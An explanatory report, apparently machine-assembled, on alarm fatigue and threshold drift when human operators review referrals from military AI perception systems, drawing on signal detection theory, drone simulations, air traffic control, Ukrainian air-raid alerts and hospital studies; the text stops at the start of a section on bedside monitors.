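# Alarm fatigue and threshold drift in human review of military AI alerts

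## How a referral threshold works and why most referrals are false

Alarm fatigue is a decline in how quickly, often or carefully people respond to alarms after many that needed no action. It is a familiar problem in hospital wards, control rooms and computer-security teams. It can also arise when a military perception system (software that labels what a camera, radar or radio receiver picks up) flags inputs as suspicious and sends them to a human operator. A flagged input may be a decoy, a spoofed signal or an object unlike anything in the system's training data. Each input sent to the operator is called a referral, and it is a false referral if the input was harmless.

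Threshold drift tends to occur alongside alarm fatigue. The people who run a referral system can usually change how suspicious an input has to be before the system refers it. Several small changes, each sensible when it was made, may add up to a system that lets through far more threats than anyone agreed to accept. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from hospitals, human-factors experiments, computer-security centres and older air-defence systems. Very little comes from fielded AI referral systems, so much of it applies only by analogy.

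### From sensor to decision

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Referral happens between understanding and deciding. For example, a drone photographs a vehicle parked under netting. A perception model labels the image "truck", and a further calculation produces an anomaly score, a number that is higher when the input looks more suspicious. If the score is above a threshold, the software sends the image to an operator, who has perhaps half a minute to call it a threat, dismiss it or ask for another look. Otherwise, the system continues with the label "truck" and no person sees the image.

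*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common families of methods for computing the score. One measures how far the model's internal representation of the input lies from its representations of the training examples. The other uses the model's uncertainty about which label to assign. In both cases the threshold is separate from the model, so it can be changed by editing a number in a settings file, without retraining or new data.

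A real threat can be missed in two ways. The system may refer it and the operator may dismiss it, or its score may fall below the threshold, so the system never refers it. A dismissed referral leaves a record that someone can review later, but an input that was never referred doesn't appear in the operator's queue.

Alarm fatigue causes operators to miss real threats. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how network-defence teams handle alerts, gives two useful measures of it. These are the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches any decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. An operator can therefore fail by not opening cases or by opening them and not examining them properly.

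Raising the threshold causes misses before the operator sees an alert. The survey distinguishes adjusting a detector, which changes how many alerts it produces, from filtering alerts it has already produced. The distinction is useful to engineers, but either change can keep a threat from reaching the operator. A filter that quietly drops certain kinds of referral has the same effect as a raised threshold, and a unit that audits only the threshold setting will not find it.

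### Hits, false referrals and sensitivity

The standard way to analyse a choice like this is signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and other electronic signals in the 1940s and 1950s. Psychologists soon adopted it. The theory assumes that the evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its stylised figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so any cut-off in that range will misclassify some patients.

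Anomaly scores behave in the same way. Harmless inputs produce one spread of scores, threats produce another that sits higher, and the two overlap. For a given threshold there are four possible outcomes. A threat above the threshold is a hit, and a threat below it is a miss. A harmless input above the threshold is a false referral, and a harmless input below it is a correct pass. The hit rate is the share of threats that score above the threshold; the false-positive rate is the share of *harmless inputs* that do. (People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of referrals that are false. The two can differ by a factor of a hundred, as will become clear.)

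Moving the threshold raises or lowers the hit rate and the false-positive rate together. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who recalls women for further tests when the probability of breast cancer is at least 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly recalls 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises those figures to 95 and 50, though the radiologist is no better at reading images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve. Finding more threats while sending fewer false referrals requires more separation between the two spreads of scores, which a better sensor or model could provide.

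The usual measure of that separation is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average threat score and the average harmless score in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a d′ of 2 and a threshold half a standard deviation above the harmless average, which gives a hit rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 31%. At a d′ of zero, the scores carry no information, so threats and harmless cases are referred at the same rate.

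d′ is independent of the threshold only if both spreads follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width "particularly suspect". It deserves suspicion in referral systems too, because their thresholds sit far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a small departure from the bell curve makes a large difference to the number of false referrals.

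The operator also has a threshold. Two people can be equally good at telling a decoy from a real vehicle but differ in how much evidence they want before they raise an alarm. Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, not because they get worse at spotting faults. A remedy aimed at the inspectors' eyesight would therefore be the wrong one.

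Psychologists call a low threshold "liberal" or "lenient" because it produces many positive decisions. In a referral system, however, a higher threshold is looser because it lets more of the suspicious inputs pass unchecked.

### Rare threats swamp a good detector

None of this yet explains why most referrals should be false. The missing quantity is the base rate, the share of all inputs that are real threats. What an operator cares about is the positive predictive value, the share of referrals that are real threats, and it follows from Bayes' theorem:

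positive predictive value = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-positive rate. When b is tiny, the harmless inputs are so numerous that even a small f outweighs everything else in the formula.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about computer security, and opened with the example of a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they neglect the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

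Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, twenty of which come from two intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The hit rate matters much less. At the lower false-positive rate, cutting the hit rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that detectors could get down to 1 in 100,000 while catching even half of intrusions.

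The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but Axelsson also claimed that a low share of real alarms would teach the security officer to ignore them all. Axelsson extrapolated this from studies of plant control rooms, since nobody had then run the experiment in intrusion detection. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) of the US Army Research Laboratory found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear understanding of what a "low" false-alarm rate means.

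Real alert logs largely fit this argument. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from the security centre of a US supercomputing facility between 2018 and 2022. The centre has nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although an automatic system handled some of them from 2020. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with a successful attack.

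That figure depends heavily on what counts as real. At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and counting those as threats would make the positive predictive value thousands of times higher. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule had correctly matched its target but the cause was innocent, such as outdated software that the organisation had decided to keep. A military referral system would have its own benign triggers. A detector that flags a friendly vehicle with improvised armour has made no technical error, because the vehicle is unlike the training data, but the operator has still spent half a minute on a vehicle that poses no threat. The study covers one centre with an unusually open network, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Even with so many alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts at all.

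### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to be easy to follow. Forty platforms, such as drones and ground sensors, produce 20,000 inputs an hour. Four of these are threats, so the base rate is 1 in 5,000. Scores for threats and for harmless inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, and d′ is 3. A detector with this d′ is good, and would score a random threat higher than a random harmless input 98% of the time.

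Suppose the unit sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Each hour, the system then refers 3 threats, 75% of the total, along with about 200 harmless inputs, so only 1.5% of referrals are real. Someone watching the referrals from a single platform would get a false one every twelve minutes and a real one about every thirteen hours, so they could work a whole shift without seeing a real one.

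Checking 203 referrals at 30 seconds each takes 1 hour and 41 minutes, and that many arrive every hour. Two operators could just about keep up if they did nothing else. A single operator would have under 18 seconds for each case, or could spend the full 30 seconds on 120 of them and leave the other 83 unopened.

If the unit raises the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1%, false referrals fall to about 20 an hour. The operator has much less checking to do, about 11 minutes of each hour. But the system now refers only 46% of the threats, so the number that pass with no human check rises from 1 an hour to a little over 2.

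Nobody in the unit is likely to notice that second change. Axelsson points out that when threats are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detector's hit rate. In the example, more than 99.98% of the unreferred inputs are harmless at either setting. Someone who spot-checked a few hundred of them would almost certainly find no threats, either before or after the change.

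Even if the unit raised the threshold further, to 4 standard deviations, only half of the referrals would be real, and the system would refer just 16% of the threats. A better detector would help more. With a d′ of 4 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the system would refer 82% of the threats, though six out of seven referrals would still be false.

### When raising the threshold is the right decision

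It would be easy to conclude from this that a unit should never raise its threshold. That would be a mistake, because a referral is only useful if the operator recognises the threat in it. What matters is the share of threats that get through both steps:

threats caught = share referred × share of those recognised

Suppose operators facing 200 false referrals an hour are so overloaded that they recognise only half of the threats referred to them. The unit then catches 75% × 50%, or about 37%, of all threats at the lower threshold. If the same operators recognise 90% when there are only 20 false referrals an hour, the unit catches 46% × 90%, or about 42%, at the higher threshold, even though the system refers fewer threats.

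The 50% and 90% recognition rates are assumptions, and the conclusion depends entirely on them. The lower threshold would catch more threats if overloaded operators recognised more than about 56% of those they received. If recognition stayed at 50% after the change, perhaps because operators had already formed the habit of dismissing referrals, the higher threshold would catch only 23% of threats, far fewer than before. A commander who raises the threshold to give operators more time is therefore relying on them to use that time well. This can be a reasonable decision, but the unit has to measure recognition to know whether it worked.

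There is a general rule for choosing a threshold, which Swets and colleagues credit to the signal-detection theorists Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. It uses the likelihood ratio: how probable a given score is if the input is a threat, divided by how probable the same score is if the input is harmless. In a simplified form that folds the benefits of right decisions into the costs of wrong ones, the rule is to refer an input when

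likelihood ratio > (odds against a threat) × (cost of a false referral / cost of a miss)

The threshold should be higher when threats are rarer and lower when misses are more harmful. In the example, the odds against a threat are about 5,000 to 1. If the unit considers one miss as bad as 5,000 false referrals, the two factors cancel, and the system should refer any score that a threat is more likely to produce than a harmless input is. That puts the threshold at 1.5 standard deviations, halfway between the two averages, and the system refers 93% of the threats. If the unit considers a miss only as bad as 500 false referrals, the threshold rises to about 2.27 and the system refers 77% of the threats.

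The rule also works backwards, and I think this is the more revealing way to use it.

Every threshold implies a weight for a miss, even if nobody chose that weight. The table gives the weight for each setting in the example.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Threats referred | False referrals an hour | Share of referrals that are real | Checking time needed per hour | Implied cost of a miss, in false referrals |
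|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 93% | 1,336 | 0.3% | 11 h 10 min | 5,000 |
| 2.27 | 77% | 234 | 1.3% | 1 h 58 min | 500 |
| 2.33 | 75% | 200 | 1.5% | 1 h 41 min | about 420 |
| 3.09 | 46% | 20 | 8.5% | 11 min | about 42 |

A unit that lowers its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% is acting as if a missed threat had become ten times less serious, though few commanders would sign a statement saying so.

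In the top row, a threshold of 1.5 needs more than eleven operators checking without a break, and the rule doesn't account for whether the unit has them. It also treats every false referral as equally harmful, when the two-hundredth in an hour may do far more harm than the twentieth because it degrades the checking of everything else in the queue. The rule can account for part of this. If operators recognise only half of the threats they receive, the benefit of referring a threat is halved, and the best threshold in the top row rises from 1.5 to about 1.73. But the recognition rate itself depends on the number of false referrals, and that relationship has to be found by watching operators work.

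### Why the field is worse than the test range

The two spreads of scores have stayed fixed so far in this explanation, but in the field they move. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the model learned from. Many anomaly scores are meant to detect such inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection.

Two kinds of change matter. In a semantic shift, the system encounters a kind of object it has no label for. In a covariate shift, the objects are the same but the conditions differ, as when a model trained on daytime images has to work at night. Hodge and colleagues list causes of covariate shift that would be familiar to any army: blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings that vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers planned for. Training data also have gaps, because some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record. A move to new terrain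 can bring both shifts at once, with different light and soil as well as unfamiliar buildings and vehicles.

A small shift in scores is enough to overwhelm the operators. Suppose, in the invented example, that new terrain adds half a standard deviation to every harmless score. At the 2.33 threshold, false referrals rise from 200 an hour to about 680. At 3.09, they rise from 20 to about 96. The proportional increase is larger at the higher threshold because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster farther from the mean.

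The obvious response is to raise the threshold by half a standard deviation as well. If the new terrain has raised the threat scores by the same amount, this restores the original rates of detection and false referral exactly. If the threat scores have not changed, getting back to 200 false referrals an hour cuts the share of threats referred from 75% to 57%. The operators cannot tell which case they are in, because the increase in false referrals looks the same in both.

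Experiments suggest that the separation often shrinks. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors that relied on statistics from the training data fell to an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of around 0.5, which is no better than chance; a perfect detector scores 1. In the 40-platform example, that would be a d′ of zero, and a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would refer one threat every 25 hours. These were severe corruptions of ordinary photographs, so the result is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

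In the same paper, familiar and unfamiliar images remained separable under corruption, but the direction that separated them had moved. A method that keeps re-estimating this direction from incoming images recovered much of the loss. On corrupted images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, it lowered the false-positive rate at a 95% hit rate by 40 percentage points compared with earlier methods. That is real progress, but a referral queue needs more, because each percentage point in the example adds 200 false referrals an hour. The main tests also used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which is far from one threat in 5,000 inputs.

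Li and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that the common scores measure the wrong thing and that no adjustment will fully repair them. A score based on uncertainty will flag a familiar object that is ambiguous, such as a truck half hidden by trees, and will pass a novel object that the model misclassifies with high confidence. A score based on distance fails when the model never learned the features that distinguish the new object. When they trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard distance score reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because the model's representations of dogs and cats overlapped. They disagree with Lee and colleagues partly about how similar the unfamiliar objects are to the familiar ones. On this view, decoys are a hard case because they are designed to resemble real targets.

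Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would produce false referrals, because unfamiliar objects are not always hostile. Most unfamiliar objects on a battlefield are presumably things like civilian vehicles, wreckage and farm machinery.

Researchers disagree about whether a system should refer familiar objects just because the weather is bad. Some think a good model should cope with fog, and detectors should look only for new kinds of object. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection (2026)* disputes this for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, arguing that some changes in conditions hide or distort the cues that a reliable decision needs. The argument also seems to apply to a sensor in fog. Referring a badly degraded image may be the right decision even if the object turns out to be harmless, so "false" is a slightly unfair name for such a referral, though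 it still takes up the operator's time.

One alternative is to monitor the conditions separately from the objects. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds (2026)* tests whether software can recognise that an image as a whole has departed from normal operating conditions, without judging whether each detection is correct. A unit could use such a warning to trace a sudden flood of referrals to a dirty lens. The tests used everyday photographs with artificial damage, so they don't show how well this works with military sensors.

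Such warnings also face a trade-off between speed and reliability. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models (2026)* compared tools for detecting changes in overhead imagery. Tools that check each image on its own can work in real time, but their accuracy was modest. Tools that compare batches of images detected changes effectively once they had enough images, which take time to collect. False referrals continue during that wait, and changing the threshold is the only immediate way to reduce them.

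## How operators respond after many false alarms

In the 40-platform example, the best threshold depended on how many of the referred threats the operators recognised, and the recognition rates of 50% and 90% were guesses. Psychologists have run experiments for decades on how false alarms affect people's responses. They usually find a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have had many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all. The effect appears in many laboratory tasks, though its size depends heavily on what else the operator has to do. Researchers who looked for it in live air traffic control did not find it.

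### Why an operator might stop checking

Several different causes can produce the same slow or careless response, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest response is habituation, in which people react less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. People who live beside a railway, for example, stop noticing the trains. Habituation should grow with the number of repetitions, and a new sound or a long break should reverse it.

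An operator who loses trust comes to believe that the detector is unreliable. In *Cry Wolf* (1983), Breznitz warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later warned them again. Their bodies reacted less strongly to the later warning, which Breznitz attributed to lost credibility. An operator who distrusts a detector in general should doubt it both when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. Loss of trust therefore predicts that operators will check the raw sensor feed more between referrals, whereas habituation does not.

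Operators may also be sensibly choosing to finish another job before opening the next referral, because few referrals are real. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) interrupted people's work on a tracking task with warnings. People took longer to respond when the warnings had a lower positive predictive value. If this explanation is right, telling operators that 98% of referrals are false should slow them as much as letting them learn it from experience.

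However, ignoring all referrals would rarely be sensible. When 1.5% of referrals are real, checking one is worthwhile as long as missing a threat is more than about 68 times as bad as doing a check, and most commanders would consider it far worse than that. But the operator spends time and effort on every check, while a missed threat usually harms someone else.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, answering about half when half were true. Most of the others answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. The majority's strategy, called probability matching, is a poor one for people who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time,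 while answering a random three quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

If only 1.5% of referrals were real threats, operators who matched their response rate to that figure would miss almost all of the threats. An operator who received 203 referrals an hour and opened a random 1.5% of them would open about three an hour and find a real threat about once a day. Operators who can see some of the image before deciding whether to open it should do much better, because their choices will not be random.

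A fourth explanation is that referrals compete with other tasks for the operator's attention. If so, false referrals should do a great deal of harm when the operator is busy and little when the operator has time to spare.

The last explanation applies even to an operator who examines every referral. People searching images miss rare targets more often than common ones, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In later work, Wolfe and colleagues traced most of the effect to a rise in the searchers' own threshold for reporting a target.

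In an operator's queue of referrals, the prevalence of real threats equals the positive predictive value, which was 1.5% at the lower threshold in the example and 8.5% at the higher one. Wolfe's figures suggest that operators would recognise about 70% of the threats in the first queue and about 84% in the second. The unit would then catch 52% of all threats at the lower threshold (75% × 70%) and 39% at the higher one (46% × 84%). Wolfe's figures come from luggage-like pictures, so applying them to drone images is speculative. Still, the low-prevalence effect alone looks too weak to justify raising the threshold, so the justification would have to be overload or operators not opening referrals at all.

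### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

A detector affects its operator even when it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to take no action while it stays silent. An operator with high compliance opens a referral at once, while one with high reliance leaves the unreferred images alone and gets on with other work.

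Meyer had argued earlier that compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. On this account, false alarms make people slower to respond to alarms, and misses make them watch the raw data when they could be doing something else.

When threats are rare, as in the 40-platform example, nearly every input the system does not refer is harmless at either threshold. An operator therefore has almost equally good grounds for assuming that an unreferred input is harmless whether the system refers 75% of threats or 46%. Raising the threshold gives the operator a reason to take referrals more seriously, but almost no noticeable reason to watch the rest of the feed more closely.

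### Experiments with simulated drones

The closest laboratory work to military referral comes from the University of Illinois, where researchers had people fly simulated drones with imperfect alarms. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew to a series of targets and reported what they saw there. On the way, they looked for small camouflaged targets and watched gauges for ten system failures.

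One group had no alarm for the failures, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of error to expect. They also tracked the pilots' eyes to measure how soon after an alarm each pilot looked at the gauges.

| Alarm | Failures detected when busy | Response time when busy | Time to first look at gauges when busy | Camouflaged targets found when not busy |
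|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s | 89% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s | 82% |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s | 75% |
| Prone to misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4.0 s | 61% |

Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms detected fewer than half as many failures as busy pilots with no alarm. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, only three seconds less than pilots with no alarm, and then spent about seven seconds longer than usual making sure that the failure was real. Pilots whose alarm was prone to misses looked at the gauges as quickly as those with a perfect alarm, but they spent 19% of their time watching them, compared with 6% for pilots with the perfect alarm. This divided attention seems to have made them find fewer camouflaged targets, though that difference was only marginally significant.

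Pilots who weren't busy detected every failure in all four groups, and even the alarm that often went off falsely cut their response time from 7.2 seconds to 3.0. Competition from other tasks must therefore account for much of the harm. Habituation is an unlikely explanation, because three false alarms are hardly enough to cause it. The pilots knew in advance to expect false alarms, which may have been enough to slow them. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

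Dixon and Wickens (2006) reported a similar pattern in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, which describes two experiments with 32 and 24 participants. False alarms were associated with worse detection of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. They concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent, as Meyer's account implies.

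A study with more false alarms complicated this conclusion. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students a joystick tracking task and a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To spot a failure, the students had to work out whether the needle had left a range such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Over 80 trials, one group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the failures.

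The students whose alarm was prone to false alarms still reported 93% of the failures it caught, compared with 96% for the group with a perfect alarm. But they took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for the other group, presumably because they were checking the gauge first. Even so, they agreed with 35% of the false alarms. In this task, false alarms made students worse at telling real failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03 for students with no alarm. The students' own thresholds did not change significantly, so a commander could not have fixed the problem by urging them to be more suspicious.

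The same students also tracked badly while the alarm was silent, even though it had never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge. Meyer's account does not predict this. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the whole system is faulty, without distinguishing false alarms from missed failures, which would be a loss of trust. They also offer two less psychological explanations: the frequent alarms may have disrupted the tracking, or the students may have been glancing at the gauge to be ready for the next alarm.

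The results of Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, suggest that designers should prefer false alarms to misses. Student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned them of possible collisions with other aircraft. In the first experiment, the warning system made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters. In the second, with a lower threshold, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Pilots complied less readily with the second system, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that the extra false alarms were justified.

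One reason may be that waiting helps in this task. Two aircraft on converging courses become easier to judge as they get closer, so a pilot who delays has better information. Waiting also helps with some referrals, such as a distant vehicle that a drone is approaching, but not with a single photograph. The change in false alarms was also modest, with 78% of warnings true at the first setting and 72% at the second.

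Individual differences may explain more of the disagreement. In *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory simulated the job of a tank gunner who also controls a ground robot and answers questions over the radio. Software signaled possible hostile targets through a vibrating belt and an on-screen icon. One version signaled all ten targets but also gave eight false cues, while the other gave no false cues but missed eight of the ten targets.

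The effect depended on how people rated their own ability to focus and switch their attention in a questionnaire. Low scorers followed the cues closely. They found about as many hostile targets with the version prone to false alarms as people had found with perfect cues, but they did very badly with the version prone to misses. High scorers relied on their own searching. They ignored some of the cues from the version prone to false alarms, and they found more targets than the version prone to misses cued. Across the main measures combined, false alarms did more harm to high scorers and misses did more harm to low scorers. Only twelve people used the version prone to misses, so this result is better treated as a promising idea than as a basis for choosing gunners.

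In the same work, high and low scorers did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the cues, although they used them very differently. Asking operators whether they still trust a detector may therefore reveal little about whether they are checking its referrals. Even a detector that makes no errors can draw attention away from whatever it does not flag. The software never cued neutral targets, and participants found 45% of them when working without any cues but 28% when working with perfect cues.

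In all of these experiments, alarms were true far more often than referrals would be. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues and in the Army simulation, about 56% of the alarms in the version prone to false alarms were real. The often-cited rule that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none does not carry over to rare threats, because reliability here means the share of all the detector's decisions that are correct. By that measure, the detector in the 40-platform example is 99% reliable even though 98.5% of its referrals are false, and a detector that never referred anything would be even more reliable.

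The experiments also lasted hours, while operators use real systems for months. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a sailor on a submarine who watches a cyber-security display covering nearly a thousand devices. Some alerts come from faults that the crew cannot repair at sea, and others never clear because of how the system was installed. The sailor learns which types of alert are almost always harmless and closes them without looking. This is more selective than the fatigue in the experiments, and potentially more dangerous, because an attacker who can imitate a harmless type of alert can get past the sailor every time.

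Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby contacts, and sending fewer low-value alerts when workload is high. They present the link between those data and the quality of human review as an untested hypothesis. The drone results at least support the premise that an operator's capacity to check alarms depends heavily on what else is happening.

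### Air traffic control

Air traffic control provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Controllers' radar software sounds a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close, and many of these alerts are unnecessary. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US centres. For each alert, the study determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long that took.

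In a study of air traffic controllers, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the centres with the highest false alert rates did not miss more true alerts or respond to them later, which suggests that they were not losing patience with false alerts. Aircraft did not lose safe separation more often at those centres either. Controllers often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded.

This is the strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, because the controllers were professionals doing their real jobs. However, it compares only five centres, and a false rate of 47% is low for rare-event detection. More importantly, controllers watch the traffic continuously, so they can anticipate a conflict and treat the alert as a backup. Similarly, the drone pilots with no alarm detected 92% of failures when busy because they could see the gauges for themselves. An operator who sees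 only the images a perception system refers cannot check the ones it leaves out.

Alerts at some control centres are far less accurate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* covers eleven months at a West African centre, where expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false. Misaligned position data from different sensors contributed to the false alerts. The researchers surveyed 26 controllers about the effects on their thinking and behaviour, but two true alerts were too few to measure how reliably controllers responded to real ones. A referral system with very rare threats would have the same difficulty, which is one argument for seeded tests.

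Estimates of how many US air traffic control alerts are a nuisance vary widely, mostly because researchers define a nuisance differently. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives 62% for centres handling aircraft en route and 44% for those handling traffic around airports. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites 81–87%, based on an analysis of 607 alerts in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007). The two sets of figures are probably compatible, because the higher ones seem to include alerts about real conflicts that the controller had already handled. Around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of alerts, and when they did act, they had acted before the alert in 67% of cases. Adding those early actions to the 44% gives about 81%, and the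 same calculation for en-route centres gives about 87%.

An alert that confirms what a controller already knows may damage trust less than a false alert does. It still interrupts the controller, though, and the 2007 analysis warned that frequent nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers.

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy (2026) presented the investigators' full analysis to the US Senate in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Controllers at the airport told investigators that conflict alerts were common and often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths. The radar display recorded five separate alerts in the last 18 minutes before the collision.

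The evidence doesn't support treating the collision between the jet and the Army helicopter as a case of alarm fatigue. According to an NTSB (2026) presentation, the alert first sounded 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The controller took about six seconds to respond, partly to finish an exchange with another helicopter, then asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. The investigators criticised the content of this response. The rules called for a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or a climb, which could have averted the collision.

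The investigators attributed the controller's performance to workload and expectation. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, up to twelve aircraft at once, and the helicopter crew had already said they could see the jet. The tower supervisor did not remember the alert sounding. The NTSB attributed the supervisor's reduced alertness to complacency and a long spell on duty, which are different problems from too many false alarms.

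Wilson (2026) listed desensitisation as "a concern" in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented at the board's public meeting, but the board made no finding that it had occurred. The board formally found that clearer signals of a conflict's severity would reduce the load on controllers and probably speed their response to the most critical alerts. Every conflict alert currently looks and sounds the same, whichever of three detection methods triggered it, so controllers have to work out how urgent each one is.

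### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The largest study of fading responses to wartime warnings concerns civilians. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used location data from millions of smartphones to see whether people moved towards safety when an air-raid alert began. The response was large early in the war but weakened over the following months, although the danger remained. They estimate that 8% to 15% of civilian casualties later in the study period could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

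Many of those alerts correctly warned of incoming missiles or drones, but for a person on any one street, nearly every alert ended without an explosion nearby. A warning can be accurate for a whole region and still have very low predictive value for each person who hears it. The comparison with soldiers at a screen is limited, because soldiers have orders, training and supervisors, and opening a referral takes much less effort than going to a shelter. The study is useful mainly as evidence that responses can fade even when the threat is deadly and people know it is real.

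The number of alerts in Kyiv has since reached new levels. Zoh, Kelm and Garasym (2026), in *How air raid alerts are paralyzing Kyiv*, counted 46 alerts between August 27 and 30, 2026, or about one every two hours. On August 27 alone, alerts were in force for 14 hours. They note that four one-hour alerts disrupt a working day more than a single four-hour alert, because people have to stop work, go to a shelter and return each time. Their figures cover alerts, not how many people took shelter, so they don't show whether responses have fallen further. They do show how quickly responding can become more disruptive when an attacker sends more drones, even if every alert is justified.

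## What hospitals have measured

Nurses answer alarms as part of their job, as operators answer referrals, and researchers have filmed them doing so for hundreds of hours. In these recordings, nurses who were out of the room usually took several minutes to respond to an alarm. It is harder to show that alarm fatigue slowed them, because very few of the alarms needed a response.

### How a bedside monitor produces an alarm

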